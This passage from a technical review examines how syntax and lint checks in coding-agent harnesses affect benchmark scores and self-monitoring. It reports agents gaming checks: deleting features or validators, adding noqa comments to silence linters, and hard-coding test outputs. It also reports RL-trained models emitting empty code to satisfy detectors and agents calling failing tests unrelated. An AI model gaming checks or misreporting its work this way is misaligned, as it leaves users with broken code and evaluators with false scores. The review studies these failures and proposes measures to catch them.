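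The results for the 550B model are just as hard to interpret. The diagnostics may not have helped it, or they may have helped a little while the other tools hurt its performance. Fan and colleagues kept the diagnostics on in every run with the predefined tools, so their experiment can't show which explanation is right. They warn that the comparison measures the effect of the complete set of tools.

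*Lita* (2025) found much the same pattern on Polyglot, another coding benchmark. An agent with only a terminal could outperform one with the full set of tools when the model was strong, but weaker models still needed explicit editing tools.

*CODESTRUCT* tested an edit tool with a syntax check. The model names the function, class or method to change, and the tool finds it in the syntax tree, adjusts the indentation and rejects the edit if the new tree contains a syntax error. On SWE-bench Verified, this tool and a matching one for reading code raised the share of tasks solved by frontier models by 1.2 to 5.0 percentage points, compared with agents that edit text directly. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, gained 20.8 points.

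Most of GPT-5-nano's gain seems to have come from submitting fewer empty patches. The share of its runs that failed with an empty patch fell from 46.6% to 7.2%. The syntax check could have contributed to this drop only by helping the agent out of a loop. The new way of selecting code probably contributed more, because naming a function is much easier than quoting its text exactly. The frontier models' gains are similar in size to SWE-agent's 3 points, but they also combine the effects of the check and the new selection method.

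*Beyond the Model* (2026) ran another ablation, building a harness up from its parts and testing them on ProgramBench, where agents have to write whole repositories. Adding a set of structured tools raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 4.57 points, while a component that compressed old context lowered it. The experiment did not test linting separately.

Differences of a few points also depend heavily on the model, so a gain measured with one model in one harness is a poor guide to what another model would gain. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses on a set of hard tasks. Each harness had the highest pass rate with at least one model, and no harness was reliably better than another when results were averaged over all seven. According to the paper, published comparisons of harnesses still mostly rely on single runs, the same weakness as in the SWE-agent ablation two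 years earlier.

### Languages other than Python

Almost all of this evidence comes from Python, where a linter can find syntax errors and undefined names from a single file. Ganhotra, Serhan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Resolving Java Code Repository Issues with iSWE Agent* that popular Java linters don't look for many basic mistakes because the compiler already catches them. But the compiler needs the correct versions of every library the project uses, and most projects run it through a separate build tool. In Java, a check that takes a fraction of a second in Python may therefore require building the project.

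Their agent, iSWE, divides the work to limit this overhead. The model submits one or more replacements, possibly across several files, and the harness applies them to a copy in memory. If the edit tool finds a mistake, it returns a description, and the model tries again until the tool finds no more mistakes. The files on disk stay unchanged throughout. Only building the project requires a container, an isolated environment with the right software installed.

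A compiler also catches more than SWE-agent's linter. If an edit changes `total` so that it returns text, and another Java file uses the result as a number, the project won't build. Flake8 would accept the equivalent change in Python. A check could therefore help more in Java, but each refusal takes more time, and the Python results don't show which effect is greater.

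## Errors the check misses, and passing it without fixing the problem

A syntax check can accept wrong code (a false acceptance) or refuse acceptable code (a false refusal). An agent can exploit false acceptances by deleting the code that triggers an error or adding a comment that silences the linter. Either change removes the error message, just as a repair would.

### Wrong code that passes and working code that fails

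Suppose the agent decides that `total` should skip missing prices, but writes the condition the wrong way round:

```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for p in prices:
        if p is None:
            result += p
    return result
```

The condition should be `p is not None`. This version ignores every real price and still crashes on a missing one, but it triggers none of SWE-agent's eight error codes.

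Linters have few rules about logic. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Python Linters through a Comprehensive and Systematic Empirical Study*, sorted the rules of five linters by subject. Of Flake8's 127 rules, 12 concern wrong syntax, 23 concern misused objects and only 2 concern contradictory logic. The other 90 are about style and good practice. The logic rules look for code that contradicts itself, such as a condition that requires something to be both true and false. The inverted condition in `total` contradicts only the bug report, which the linter isn't given.

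Many errors that stop a program at run time also pass the check. *Beyond Final Code* (Chen, Ma and Jiang, 2025) found that `ModuleNotFoundError` and `TypeError` were among the most common errors when agents ran Python code. The first means that Python can't find an imported module, and the second means that a value has the wrong type for an operation. The error codes that SWE-agent checks for don't cover either one.

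False refusals often involve names that a program defines while it runs. Programs that support several languages often mark text for translation with a function called `_`, as in `_("Total")`. The documentation for Python's *gettext* module describes an `install` function that makes `_` available in every module of a program. The other files don't have to define or import it, so a linter that reads one of them alone reports an undefined name. The Pyflakes developers marked a user's request to fix this "Won't Fix", according to Launchpad's *Recognize _("text") from gettext.install(...)*. They later released a fix for a similar request, Florent's *Support additional built-ins*, which asked for a way to add names such as `_` to the list of built-in names.

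Flake8's *Full Listing of Options and Their Descriptions* includes a `--builtins` option for declaring names that a program adds to Python's builtins, such as `_`. SWE-agent's command didn't use this option, so the original check would have refused every edit to a file that used `_` as an added builtin. Later versions would refuse only edits that add or rewrite a line that uses it.

Removing F821, the code for undefined names, would end these refusals and relax part of the fixed order in which SWE-agent has to make its edits, but it would also let through the missing argument in the pvlib example.

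### What goes wrong in well-formed patches

Most of SWE-agent's failures on SWE-bench Lite had little to do with syntax. GPT-4o sorted 248 of the unresolved runs by cause and labelled 52.0% of them as incorrect or overly specific implementations, meaning the agent's change didn't fix the problem or was too narrow to count as a general solution. It attributed less than half as many runs to loops of failed edits.

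Meng and colleagues did a similar analysis by hand for EviACT, the agent with a compile gate. They took 50 failed runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro from each of four benchmarks: SWE-bench Lite, SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Live (which uses more recent issues) and Defects4J (a collection of bugs in Java projects). Two annotators labeled each run with the earliest step that went wrong.

| What went wrong | Share of 200 failed runs |
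|---|---|
| The selected passages did not include the right file or function | 45.0% |
| The model had the right code but made the wrong change | 39.0% |
| The patch passed the reproducing test but failed the wider test suite | 13.5% |
| The run used up its time or its tool calls | 2.5% |

None of the 200 runs ended in a malformed patch or one that didn't compile, partly because the gate was on in every run and sent such patches back to the model. The model may still have made syntax errors along the way. But if the gate had often trapped it in endless retries, more than 5 of the 200 runs would probably have timed out.

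Agents often fail by editing the wrong place, partly because an error log shows where a program failed, which may be far from the fault. In one Java bug, a test expected the Los Angeles time zone and got GMT. A version of EviACT without guardrails searched for the word "Exception", opened an unrelated file and made 19 failed attempts to patch it before its budget ran out. Compiling those patches would not have revealed that they were in the wrong file. The full version found the relevant configuration code and fixed the bug with one patch.

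Incorrect patches can pass tests too. Meng and colleagues examined 100 patches, 25 from each of four benchmarks, that had passed all of their benchmark's tests. They judged 78 to be correct and 12 to be overfitted, meaning they passed the tests without fixing the bug in general. They could not decide about the other 10. Some overfitted patches hard-coded the expected behaviour. For example, if the only test of `total` with a missing price used the list `[5, None]`, a patch could pass by returning 5 whenever the list contained `None`.

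### Deleting the code that breaks a rule

In most of these runs the agent seems to have tried to fix the bug and got it wrong. An agent can also remove the error message without repairing anything. In the pvlib example, restoring the missing argument clears both of Flake8's errors, but so does deleting the code in the two places that use it, or adding the line `orientation_strategy = None` at the top of the function.

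The most detailed measurements of this behaviour come from *Fixed or Deleted?*, the study in which agents made unnecessary changes to correct pull requests. Its author, Laura Wynter, is affiliated with CodeAssure Labs, which makes CodeAssure, the commercial checker that the study evaluates. CodeAssure enforces a particular project's rules, not syntax. A rule might forbid console output in service code, forbid the data layer from importing a web page's code, or require a test with every new command.

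Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests, each adding a small feature to one of ten open-source projects. Three Claude models, running in Claude Code, worked on every pull request five times without CodeAssure's findings and five times with them. The findings gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair. The agents could not compile code or run tests. A separate scorer then looked for the planted defects, and a later check showed whether the repaired code compiled and still contained the feature.

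CodeAssure also warns the agent when a file that the pull request added has disappeared. Wynter measured the effect of this deletion check by repeating the runs with it switched off. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent actually fixed the defect, followed by the number in which it got rid of the defect by removing the feature.

| Model (125 runs per setting) | Repaired: alone | Repaired: findings, deletion check off | Repaired: findings, deletion check on | Feature removed: alone | Feature removed: findings, check off | Feature removed: findings, check on |
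|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 54% | 69% | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 70% | 90% | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Fable 5.1 | 45% | 85% | 93% | 44 | 17 | 0 |

Fable, the largest model, deleted most often when it worked alone, in 35% of its runs. The instruction was to fix any problems the pull request introduced, and deleting a new file literally does that. A score based only on whether the defect was gone would have given Fable 80% instead of 45% and ranked it above Sonnet, which repaired slightly more.

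Giving the models better information about the defects did not reliably stop them from deleting code. With the deletion check off, Sonnet's number of deletions barely changed when it had this information, and Haiku's rose. Turning the check on significantly raised the repair rate for both models. Fable's repair rate rose by 8 points, but this gain could be chance, partly because some of the code it rewrote instead of deleting did not compile.

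The checker's findings helped most with rules that an agent can't infer from the code. The next table counts repairs by defect type, before the compilation test.

| Type of defect | Runs per model | Haiku: alone / with findings | Sonnet: alone / with findings | Fable: alone / with findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in the code | 15 | 15 / 11 | 15 / 15 | 14 / 15 |
| Project convention | 40 | 11 / 38 | 20 / 40 | 21 / 40 |
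| Architecture rule | 45 | 5 / 35 | 19 / 41 | 13 / 45 |
| Two or three defects | 25 | 4 / 23 | 5 / 22 | 8 / 25 |

The first row is closest to what a syntax check covers. It includes errors such as renaming a function without updating the code that calls it, and the models repaired almost all of these without help. The large gains in the other rows are therefore poor evidence that a linter like SWE-agent's is useful, although three pull requests are too few to show how much help a model needs with visible errors.

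Haiku did worse on that row with the checker than without it. One pull request had broken four calls to the same function, and CodeAssure reported only one of them. In four of five runs Haiku fixed that call and stopped, whereas without the checker it repaired the defect every time. The two larger models gave the function's new parameter a default value, which fixed all four calls at once. A false acceptance can thus lead an agent to leave an error it would otherwise have fixed, because the agent may treat the lack of reported errors as a sign that it has finished.

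The deletion check also missed repairs that removed code without deleting the file. In one run, Haiku emptied a file. Across all versions of the experiment, 21 of the 202 Python repairs kept the file but deleted a validator, code that the pull request had added to check data. This satisfied a rule about which layer may import which. Wynter tested whether the 202 repairs were well formed by compiling the files and running a linter for undefined names, much as Aider does. All of them compiled, including the 21 that had deleted a validator. A compile check would have been more useful in Rust and C++, where 50 of 568 repairs did not build.

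Ordinary linters also missed most of the original defects. Nine free tools, with their standard settings, together found 8 of the 31. Ruff, a linter that shares most of Flake8's rules, found none of the seven Python defects. CodeAssure found at least part of every defect, but it had a large advantage because it had each project's rules in advance, including the types of rule that Wynter had chosen to break.

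Other features of the design make the size of the benefit uncertain. The agents with findings had different instructions and could make a second attempt, and the same team built the checker and the scorer. Wynter wrote the test for each planted defect before running any agent, but added the rules about emptied files and reverted renames after reviewing scored outcomes. Rescoring all the runs under these rules changed nine from "repaired" to "feature removed". Wynter published the outcome of every run, but outsiders can see the transcripts only under a confidentiality agreement. Agents working alone often deleted features, and that high rate doesn't depend on the checker's quality. It may overstate the risk on SWE-bench, though, because deleting an existing feature there would usually fail tests that must keep passing, while the features in this study were new and had no project tests protecting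 them.

### Silencing the linter

An agent can also leave the code alone and switch off the warning. All five linters that Yang, Zhang and colleagues studied can be controlled by comments in the code. In Flake8, the comment `# noqa: F821` at the end of a line hides an undefined name on that line. Flake8's `--disable-noqa` option makes it ignore these comments, but SWE-agent's original command did not include that option. GPT-4 Turbo could therefore have passed the check in the pvlib example by adding two comments, though it is unknown whether it ever did so.

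There is little direct evidence of agents silencing a check against a user's wishes. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of failures in coding assistants, lists an incident in which an agent responded to a type-mismatch error by silently commenting out code. One case involving a type error doesn't show how often agents do the same to get past a syntax check.

Suppression is better documented in systems that deliberately allow it as the right response to a false refusal. A `# noqa` comment would be appropriate beside `_("Total")`, where `_` exists at run time, but would hide a real bug beside `orientation_strategy`. Before *CodeCureAgent* (2025) edits anything, one part of the system decides whether a warning from SonarQube, a tool that analyses code without running it, points to a real problem. A second part then repairs the code or suppresses the warning. The model is prompted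 to prefer a single-line comment to a class-wide annotation, because the annotation could also hide warnings about code added later.

*Maintainability sensors for coding agents* describes a similar arrangement for an ordinary linter. The lint message instructs the agent to use its judgement and allows it to suppress a warning in the code or slightly raise a limit, such as the maximum length of a file. The suppressions stay visible in the code so that a person can review them, but this works only if someone does the review.

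*AgenticTyper* (2026) adds an automatic safeguard. Its agents add type information to old JavaScript projects. When they can't fix a type error without changing the program's behaviour, they add a comment that suppresses it, and if the error reflects a real bug, they mark it for a person to examine. During the first two phases, the harness converts each edited file to plain JavaScript and compares the result with the original. The conversion removes type information, so any difference means the agent has changed the program itself, and the harness alerts the agent. The comparison would catch an agent that deleted a function to get rid of a type error. It suits this task because adding types shouldn't change the program's behaviour, whereas fixing a bug must.

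### Models trained only to satisfy a checker

Reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs with a high score, provides stronger evidence that a checker can reward useless code. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes early experiments in which the score depended only on whether an automatic detector found flaws in the code. The model learned to produce empty programs or programs containing only comments, which have nothing for the detector to report.

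*BoT-GRPO* (2026) reports a comparable result for web apps. When the reward came only from a compiler and ESLint, a JavaScript linter, about 74% of the model's apps compiled but displayed a blank page. One example, meant to be a crop rotation planner, began with a plausible heading but continued with repeated, meaningless words. Adding a language model that read the code and judged whether it did the task removed this behaviour. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, cites a milder effect, in which penalties from code analysis alone push small models towards shorter answers.

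These results show what can happen when passing the check is the only goal. They don't predict how often GPT-4 Turbo would have deleted code in SWE-agent, because SWE-agent's check wasn't used to train the model, and the model also had to resolve a bug report.

Yao and colleagues solved the problem by including tests in the score:

reward = *α* × quality + (1 − *α*) × share of tests passed

Quality is 1 if the detector finds no flaws and 0 otherwise. *α* sets the balance between quality and test results, and code that doesn't run receives −1. With *α* at 0.5, an empty program that fails every test earns at most 0.5. A program that passes every test but has a detected flaw also earns 0.5, and only a program that passes every test and has no detected flaws earns 1.

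## Whether the check hides weak self-monitoring from evaluators

A resolve rate doesn't measure how many errors the model made, or whether the model or the harness detected them. SWE-agent's harness detects every error its syntax check covers as soon as the model submits an edit, so an evaluator who sees only the resolve rate could wrongly credit the model with catching them.

### Noticing, diagnosing and repairing

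To correct its own mistake, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, work out the cause and repair it. Strictly speaking, self-monitoring is only the first step, and the other two can't start without it.

If the agent indents `return` by three spaces and there is no check, it will notice the mistake only if it runs the code or rereads the file closely. With SWE-agent's check it needs to do neither, because it gets an error message immediately. The message also gives the type of error and the line, which is enough to diagnose a misplaced space but not the misdirected edit that overwrote the `for` line. The model always has to write the repair itself.

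An agent can be good at repairing errors but poor at noticing them. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) measured both abilities on the same failures. Agents wrote programs that play arcade games, manage servers or compile reports without calling a model at each step. They also wrote checks meant to detect when a program's assumptions no longer held. The researchers then changed the environment, for example by altering what an action did. In four of the five domains, Codex's checks missed 52% to 89% of the resulting failures. But when the researchers called Codex back without saying what had changed, it repaired 69 of 77 unreported failures in the game Seaquest and all 92 in two other domains.

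Writing code that will detect future failures differs from spotting a mistake in an edit, so these percentages don't apply to coding agents. Codex's weakness also depended on what it was told. The share of failures that its new programs missed in Seaquest fell from 69% to 6% when Cao and colleagues told it that only its own checks would call it back. Three open models given the same information still missed at least 84%.

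### The masking argument

The argument that a syntax check misleads evaluators has three premises:

1. A score obtained with the check on includes tasks that the agent solved only because the check pointed out an error.
2. On those tasks, an agent that would have missed the error scores the same as one that would have caught it.
3. Evaluators read the score as evidence of how well the agent copes with its own mistakes.

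If all three hold, evaluators overrate agents that are poor at noticing errors.

Two hypothetical agents attempt the same 100 tasks, and each makes a syntax error in 20 of them. In 10 of those 20, the syntax error is the only mistake. Both agents repair every error they know about, but without a check, agent A notices 9 of these 10 errors and agent B notices 3.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
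| Tasks solved without a syntax error | 40 | 40 |
| Tasks solved after a syntax error, check on | 10 | 10 |
| Tasks solved after a syntax error, check off | 9 | 3 |
| **Resolve rate, check on** | **50%** | **50%** |
| **Resolve rate, check off** | **49%** | **43%** |

The check adds 1 percentage point to agent A's resolve rate and 7 points to agent B's. A small gain doesn't prove good self-monitoring, because the agent may simply make few syntax errors. For example, an agent that made syntax errors in 2% of its runs, never noticed them, and had an otherwise correct fix in half of those runs would also gain 1 point.

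*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports a real tie of this kind outside coding. In its benchmark, ComtradeBench, an agent collects trade records from a service that sometimes fails or sends duplicates. In the original version, the harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates, fetched every page and submitted the result. A Kimi model and a Claude model both averaged 97.5 points out of 100, and a script that used no language model scored 96.8.

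The researchers then left those decisions to the model and compared the submitted records with the true ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, eight models that had been indistinguishable ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. Both changes were needed to separate the models. The old scoring rules gave invented records the same score as correct ones, and changing only the scoring left every model tied because the harness still made the decisions.

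A syntax check can hide far less from evaluators than ComtradeBench's harness could, because that harness handled the failures itself, whereas SWE-agent's model has to write every repair. SWE-bench's hidden tests already check the result. In both cases, any claim about the model's ability must meet Zhang and colleagues' condition that the model make the decisions the benchmark is meant to measure. If the harness makes some of those decisions, the evaluator can either return them to the model or describe the score as one for the whole system.

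### Errors the agent would have found anyway

Most coding agents run some code before they finish, so without the check they would learn roughly the same thing from Python's own error message a few turns later. The check then saves time but doesn't change the outcome, so the task doesn't count as one the agent solved only because of the check. The missing argument in the pvlib example is harder to find by running code, because the module still loads.

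In SWE-agent's ablation, about nine of the 54 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo solved with linting, or a sixth of its score, depended on the check. This is a rough estimate, with a confidence interval from zero to two-fifths.

On the full benchmark, the check refused at least one edit in 39.5% of the runs that solved their task. If the proportion was similar on Lite, this happened in about 21 of the 54 solved tasks. Based on the figures above, nine of these would have depended on the check. The agent would have solved the other 12 without it, because it would have found the error itself, or because the refused edit was harmless or a deliberate step in a longer change. This split is too uncertain to rely on. The upper end of the interval is about 21 tasks, so the results are compatible with the agent needing the check in all of these runs or in none.

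Unnoticed syntax errors can account for far fewer failures among the strongest current models. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, runs them with a shell and no syntax check on their edits. On its *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 had solved 97% of the 500 tasks by September 2026. It failed only 15 tasks, so syntax errors it didn't notice can't have caused more than 15 failures. The model may have recalled some fixes from memory, which would also have reduced the number of errors it made.

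### Self-correction without outside feedback

The check can hide a difference between agents only if some agents fail to notice errors they could repair. Research on self-correction has found this failure in language models, mostly in mathematics and logic problems.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave models the same error in two positions. In one version, the error appeared in the user's message. In the other, Tsui placed it in the model's own unfinished answer and let the model continue. If a model corrects the user's error but not its own, it can't be for lack of knowledge. Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and defines it as

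blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error and 28% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The 14 open models Tsui tested, none of which had been trained to reason at length, averaged a similar 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, although the word contains no information about what is wrong. Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The typical example in the ordinary instruction-following data sets contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two data sets produced by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 and 170 such words, respectively. Newer models trained on data from reasoning models should therefore be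 better at catching their own errors.

However, planted errors may be unusually easy to catch. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and put them in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may not have known enough to catch the rest. Still, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that self-correction methods improved results both with and without external resources, though more steadily with them.

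Recent coding agents still overlook most of their own errors when nobody reports them. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents build software features in two to ten stages, each extending the code from the stage before. Hidden tests checked every stage, but the agents never saw the results. In stages that followed a failed one, the agents missed the earlier error 94.9% of the time. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. Three language models assigned these labels, and a researcher who independently labelled 60 of the stages agreed with them on 56.

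The agents ran their own tests, but the results only weakly predicted whether the hidden tests for the new behaviour would pass. Those hidden tests passed 52.7% of the time when an agent's last test had passed, and 45.2% of the time when it had failed. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent described the failure as unrelated or already present, but it had checked this by running the same test on the earlier code in only 23 of those 321.

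Few of these errors were of the kind that SWE-agent's linter detects. In 18.1% of the stages that failed the tests for new behaviour, the hidden tests didn't compile, most often because names or types in the agent's code didn't match those in the tests. Many of the other failures came from faulty logic or a misread specification. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, by contrast, agents repaired nearly all the visible defects, which suggests that an agent's record on syntax errors poorly predicts how well it notices deeper ones. However, the agents were asked to look for problems in only one of the two studies, which is an important difference.

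### What logs preserve

The transcript records refused edits even though a summary score doesn't show them. SWE-agent's error message has fixed wording, so a text search can find every refusal and what the model did next. Yang and colleagues drew their recovery statistics from records of this kind.

Analysing transcripts is becoming a normal part of evaluation. For *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined 6,390 transcripts for faulty tool use and typical ways of failing. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from AISI, METR and other organisations, recommends text searches for standard error messages. It also reports that searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" was an unreliable way to find runs in which a model had declined to continue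 a cybersecurity task, because models declined in too many different ways. Cases where a model notices its own mistake unprompted are also hard to find by text search. A thought such as "I seem to have deleted the loop" follows no fixed pattern, so a person or another model has to read the transcripts to find it.

Even with a complete log, an evaluator can't tell what would have happened without the check. The error message always appears before the agent has a chance to notice a bad edit by itself. In the invented example, with the check on, the logs of agents A and B would both show 20 runs with a syntax error, all followed by a repair. The evaluator would learn that the agents make errors and can fix them, but not that B would have missed most of them without the check.

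### The model or the whole system

Readers can easily take a resolve rate as a fact about the model, though evaluators may not intend it as a measure of self-monitoring. Coding leaderboards rank entries by model name, and according to *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), they often leave the harness undisclosed or let it vary between entries. Readers who attribute the whole score to the model therefore include whatever the syntax check contributed.

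One reply is that users get the harness too, so if the deployed agent has a syntax check, a score with the check on better predicts how it will perform. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, argues for evaluating the model and harness as a unit. In one of Lewis's comparisons, which used the same model and a tight limit on context, a harness that shortened old tool results and responded to stalled work raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169.

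A model's score with the check predicts its performance in deployment only if the harness stays the same. SWE-agent and OpenHands no longer lint edits by default, so a model that scored well with a check may be deployed without one. The check also covers only a narrow class of errors, and evaluators who care about self-monitoring probably worry more about mistakes that no tool will report.

Removing tools can also make a model look less capable than it is, which matters most to evaluators testing whether it could do something dangerous. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models for such abilities, advises giving a model the best available harness and tools. It distinguishes "real" failures, which have no obvious fix, from "spurious" ones, which a little training or harness work would remove. One of its examples of a spurious failure is an agent submitting an answer without checking it,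 despite having plenty of budget left. METR recommends fixing that failure, or even counting the run as a success. Someone studying self-monitoring would instead treat it as the main finding.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives the same reason for using external tools and agent harnesses, which is to avoid underestimating what a model can do. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Both organisations want to estimate what the model could achieve with help. An evaluator can correctly report either that estimate or the model's performance without help, provided they say which one the score represents.

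### Which harness evaluators use

Several leaderboards use mini-SWE-agent, a harness that does not check edits. SWE-bench uses it for its default comparison, which it calls "Bash Only". Vals AI also uses it, explaining that it "puts the evaluation burden squarely on the model rather than the harness". Vals AI accepts that a better harness may exist for any given model but prefers to treat all models alike.

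A shell-only run removes the syntax check's effect on the score, but it doesn't measure self-monitoring separately. A model may do well because it notices its errors or because it makes very few. The score also depends on how well the model uses the shell. Vals AI says that high-scoring models tend to be proficient with command-line tools. In the harness comparison by Fan and colleagues, some models solved many fewer tasks without dedicated tools, for reasons unrelated to syntax errors.

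Epoch AI, a research group, instead gives models a shell and two editing tools in its *SWE-bench Verified*. One resembles Anthropic's exact-string editor, and the other applies patches in OpenAI's format. Epoch chose these because they come from the two leading providers of coding models, other developers often adopt them, and they have changed little over several generations. A harness can put a model at a disadvantage, as Epoch had found earlier. When Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, ran models for Epoch with SWE-agent's tools, some models often failed to call the tools correctly, and those runs failed.

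Recent models seem to lose little performance on average when they run in a plain harness. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Code and Codex with METR's own general-purpose harnesses and found no significant difference in time horizon for either Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. Time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. *What Does a Harness Buy?* reached a similar result by comparing the effect of switching harnesses with the effect of rerunning the same one. On 45 hard tasks, each changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. On a larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 percentage points when averaged over four models.

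Averages can hide larger effects for particular models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses, and with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. Only OpenCode normally reports language-server errors after an edit, but these results provide little evidence about the effect of those reports. The runs had no internet access, so OpenCode could not have downloaded a missing language server, and its lower scores with Qwen coincided with responses that reached the output length limit.

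Academic guidance now focuses on disclosure. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) asks benchmark reports to identify both the model and the harness configuration. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) go further and say evaluators should compare models only by running them all in one specified harness, or by testing them all in several harnesses and reporting how much each factor contributes. They argue that the harness often matters more than the model, though the later comparison with reruns makes this doubtful as a general claim. They also expect a harness that stresses verification to help an overconfident model more than a cautious one. Agents A and B differ in this way, and a test in one harness can't reveal it.

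### Measures that separate the agent from the check

To find out what an agent notices by itself, an evaluator can run the linter but hide its output. After every command, including shell edits, the harness would lint the changed files and write any new errors to a log that the model never sees. Combined with runs where the model sees the linter's output, this makes five measures possible.

| Measure | What to count | Check setting |
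|---|---|---|
| Validity of first attempts | Share of changes whose first edit introduces no listed error | Any |
| Unprompted detection | Share of errors that the agent notices without a linter message | Off, with hidden linting |
| Steps until detection | Turns between the faulty edit and the first sign that the agent has noticed | Off, with hidden linting |
| Recovery rate | Share of reported errors that the agent repairs | Advisory or blocking |
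| Resolve rate | Share of tasks solved | Off, advisory and blocking |

The measure of edit validity should count only the first attempt at each change, because one stuck agent can produce dozens of faulty retries. The evaluator also has to allow for deliberate intermediate steps, such as adding a `try:` line before the rest of the block, since the agent hasn't overlooked an error it planned to remove. The errors an agent most clearly missed are those still present when it submits its patch.

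An evaluator measuring whether an agent detects its errors unprompted should distinguish at least three outcomes: the agent noticed the error while reading the file, noticed it after running the code, or never noticed it. Only the first is self-monitoring in the strict sense, but the evaluator should record the second too, because choosing to run the code is a useful habit. The agent's instructions must also match whether the syntax check is on. The documentation SWE-agent gives the model mentions the linter, and an agent that expects the harness to catch its errors may look for them less.

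The average number of steps until detection can mislead if the evaluator leaves out errors that the agent never found. Suppose agent A finds nine of ten errors after an average of five steps, while agent B finds only three, after two steps each. B has the better average only because it missed the harder errors. The share of errors found within a fixed number of steps avoids this problem. Control lag, a similar-sounding measure that Zhang and colleagues propose for harnesses, runs from when the harness detects an anomaly to when the correction reaches the model, so SWE-agent's blocking check would score almost perfectly on it with any model.

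Evaluators should measure the recovery rate over several turns, so that reading more of the file before trying again doesn't count as a failure, as it did in Yang and colleagues' statistics. They should also confirm that the repaired code still works as intended, since an agent could pass the linter by deleting the faulty lines.

The most direct measure of how much weak self-monitoring the check hides combines detection with recovery. Cao and colleagues calculate the share of all failures that the program's checks miss but the agent repairs once called. For syntax errors, an evaluator could make two copies of a run when the hidden linter records an error, then let the agent continue with the diagnostics in one copy and without a message in the other. The check makes up for weak self-monitoring on the errors that the agent repairs only with the diagnostics. If every error in the invented example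 counted equally, the share of such errors would be 10% for agent A and 70% for agent B.

Strong models make few syntax errors, so there may be too few natural errors to measure. Planting the same errors in every agent's code would give a larger and fairer sample, but Tsui's results suggest that models catch planted errors more easily than their own.

Comparing each agent's resolve rates with the check off, advisory and blocking would show how much the agent gains from the diagnostics and how much more it gains from enforcement. If resolve rates varied randomly as much as SWE-agent's did on the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, an evaluator would need about four runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Counting errors individually takes fewer runs, because the many tasks in which the agent made no syntax error don't dilute the result.
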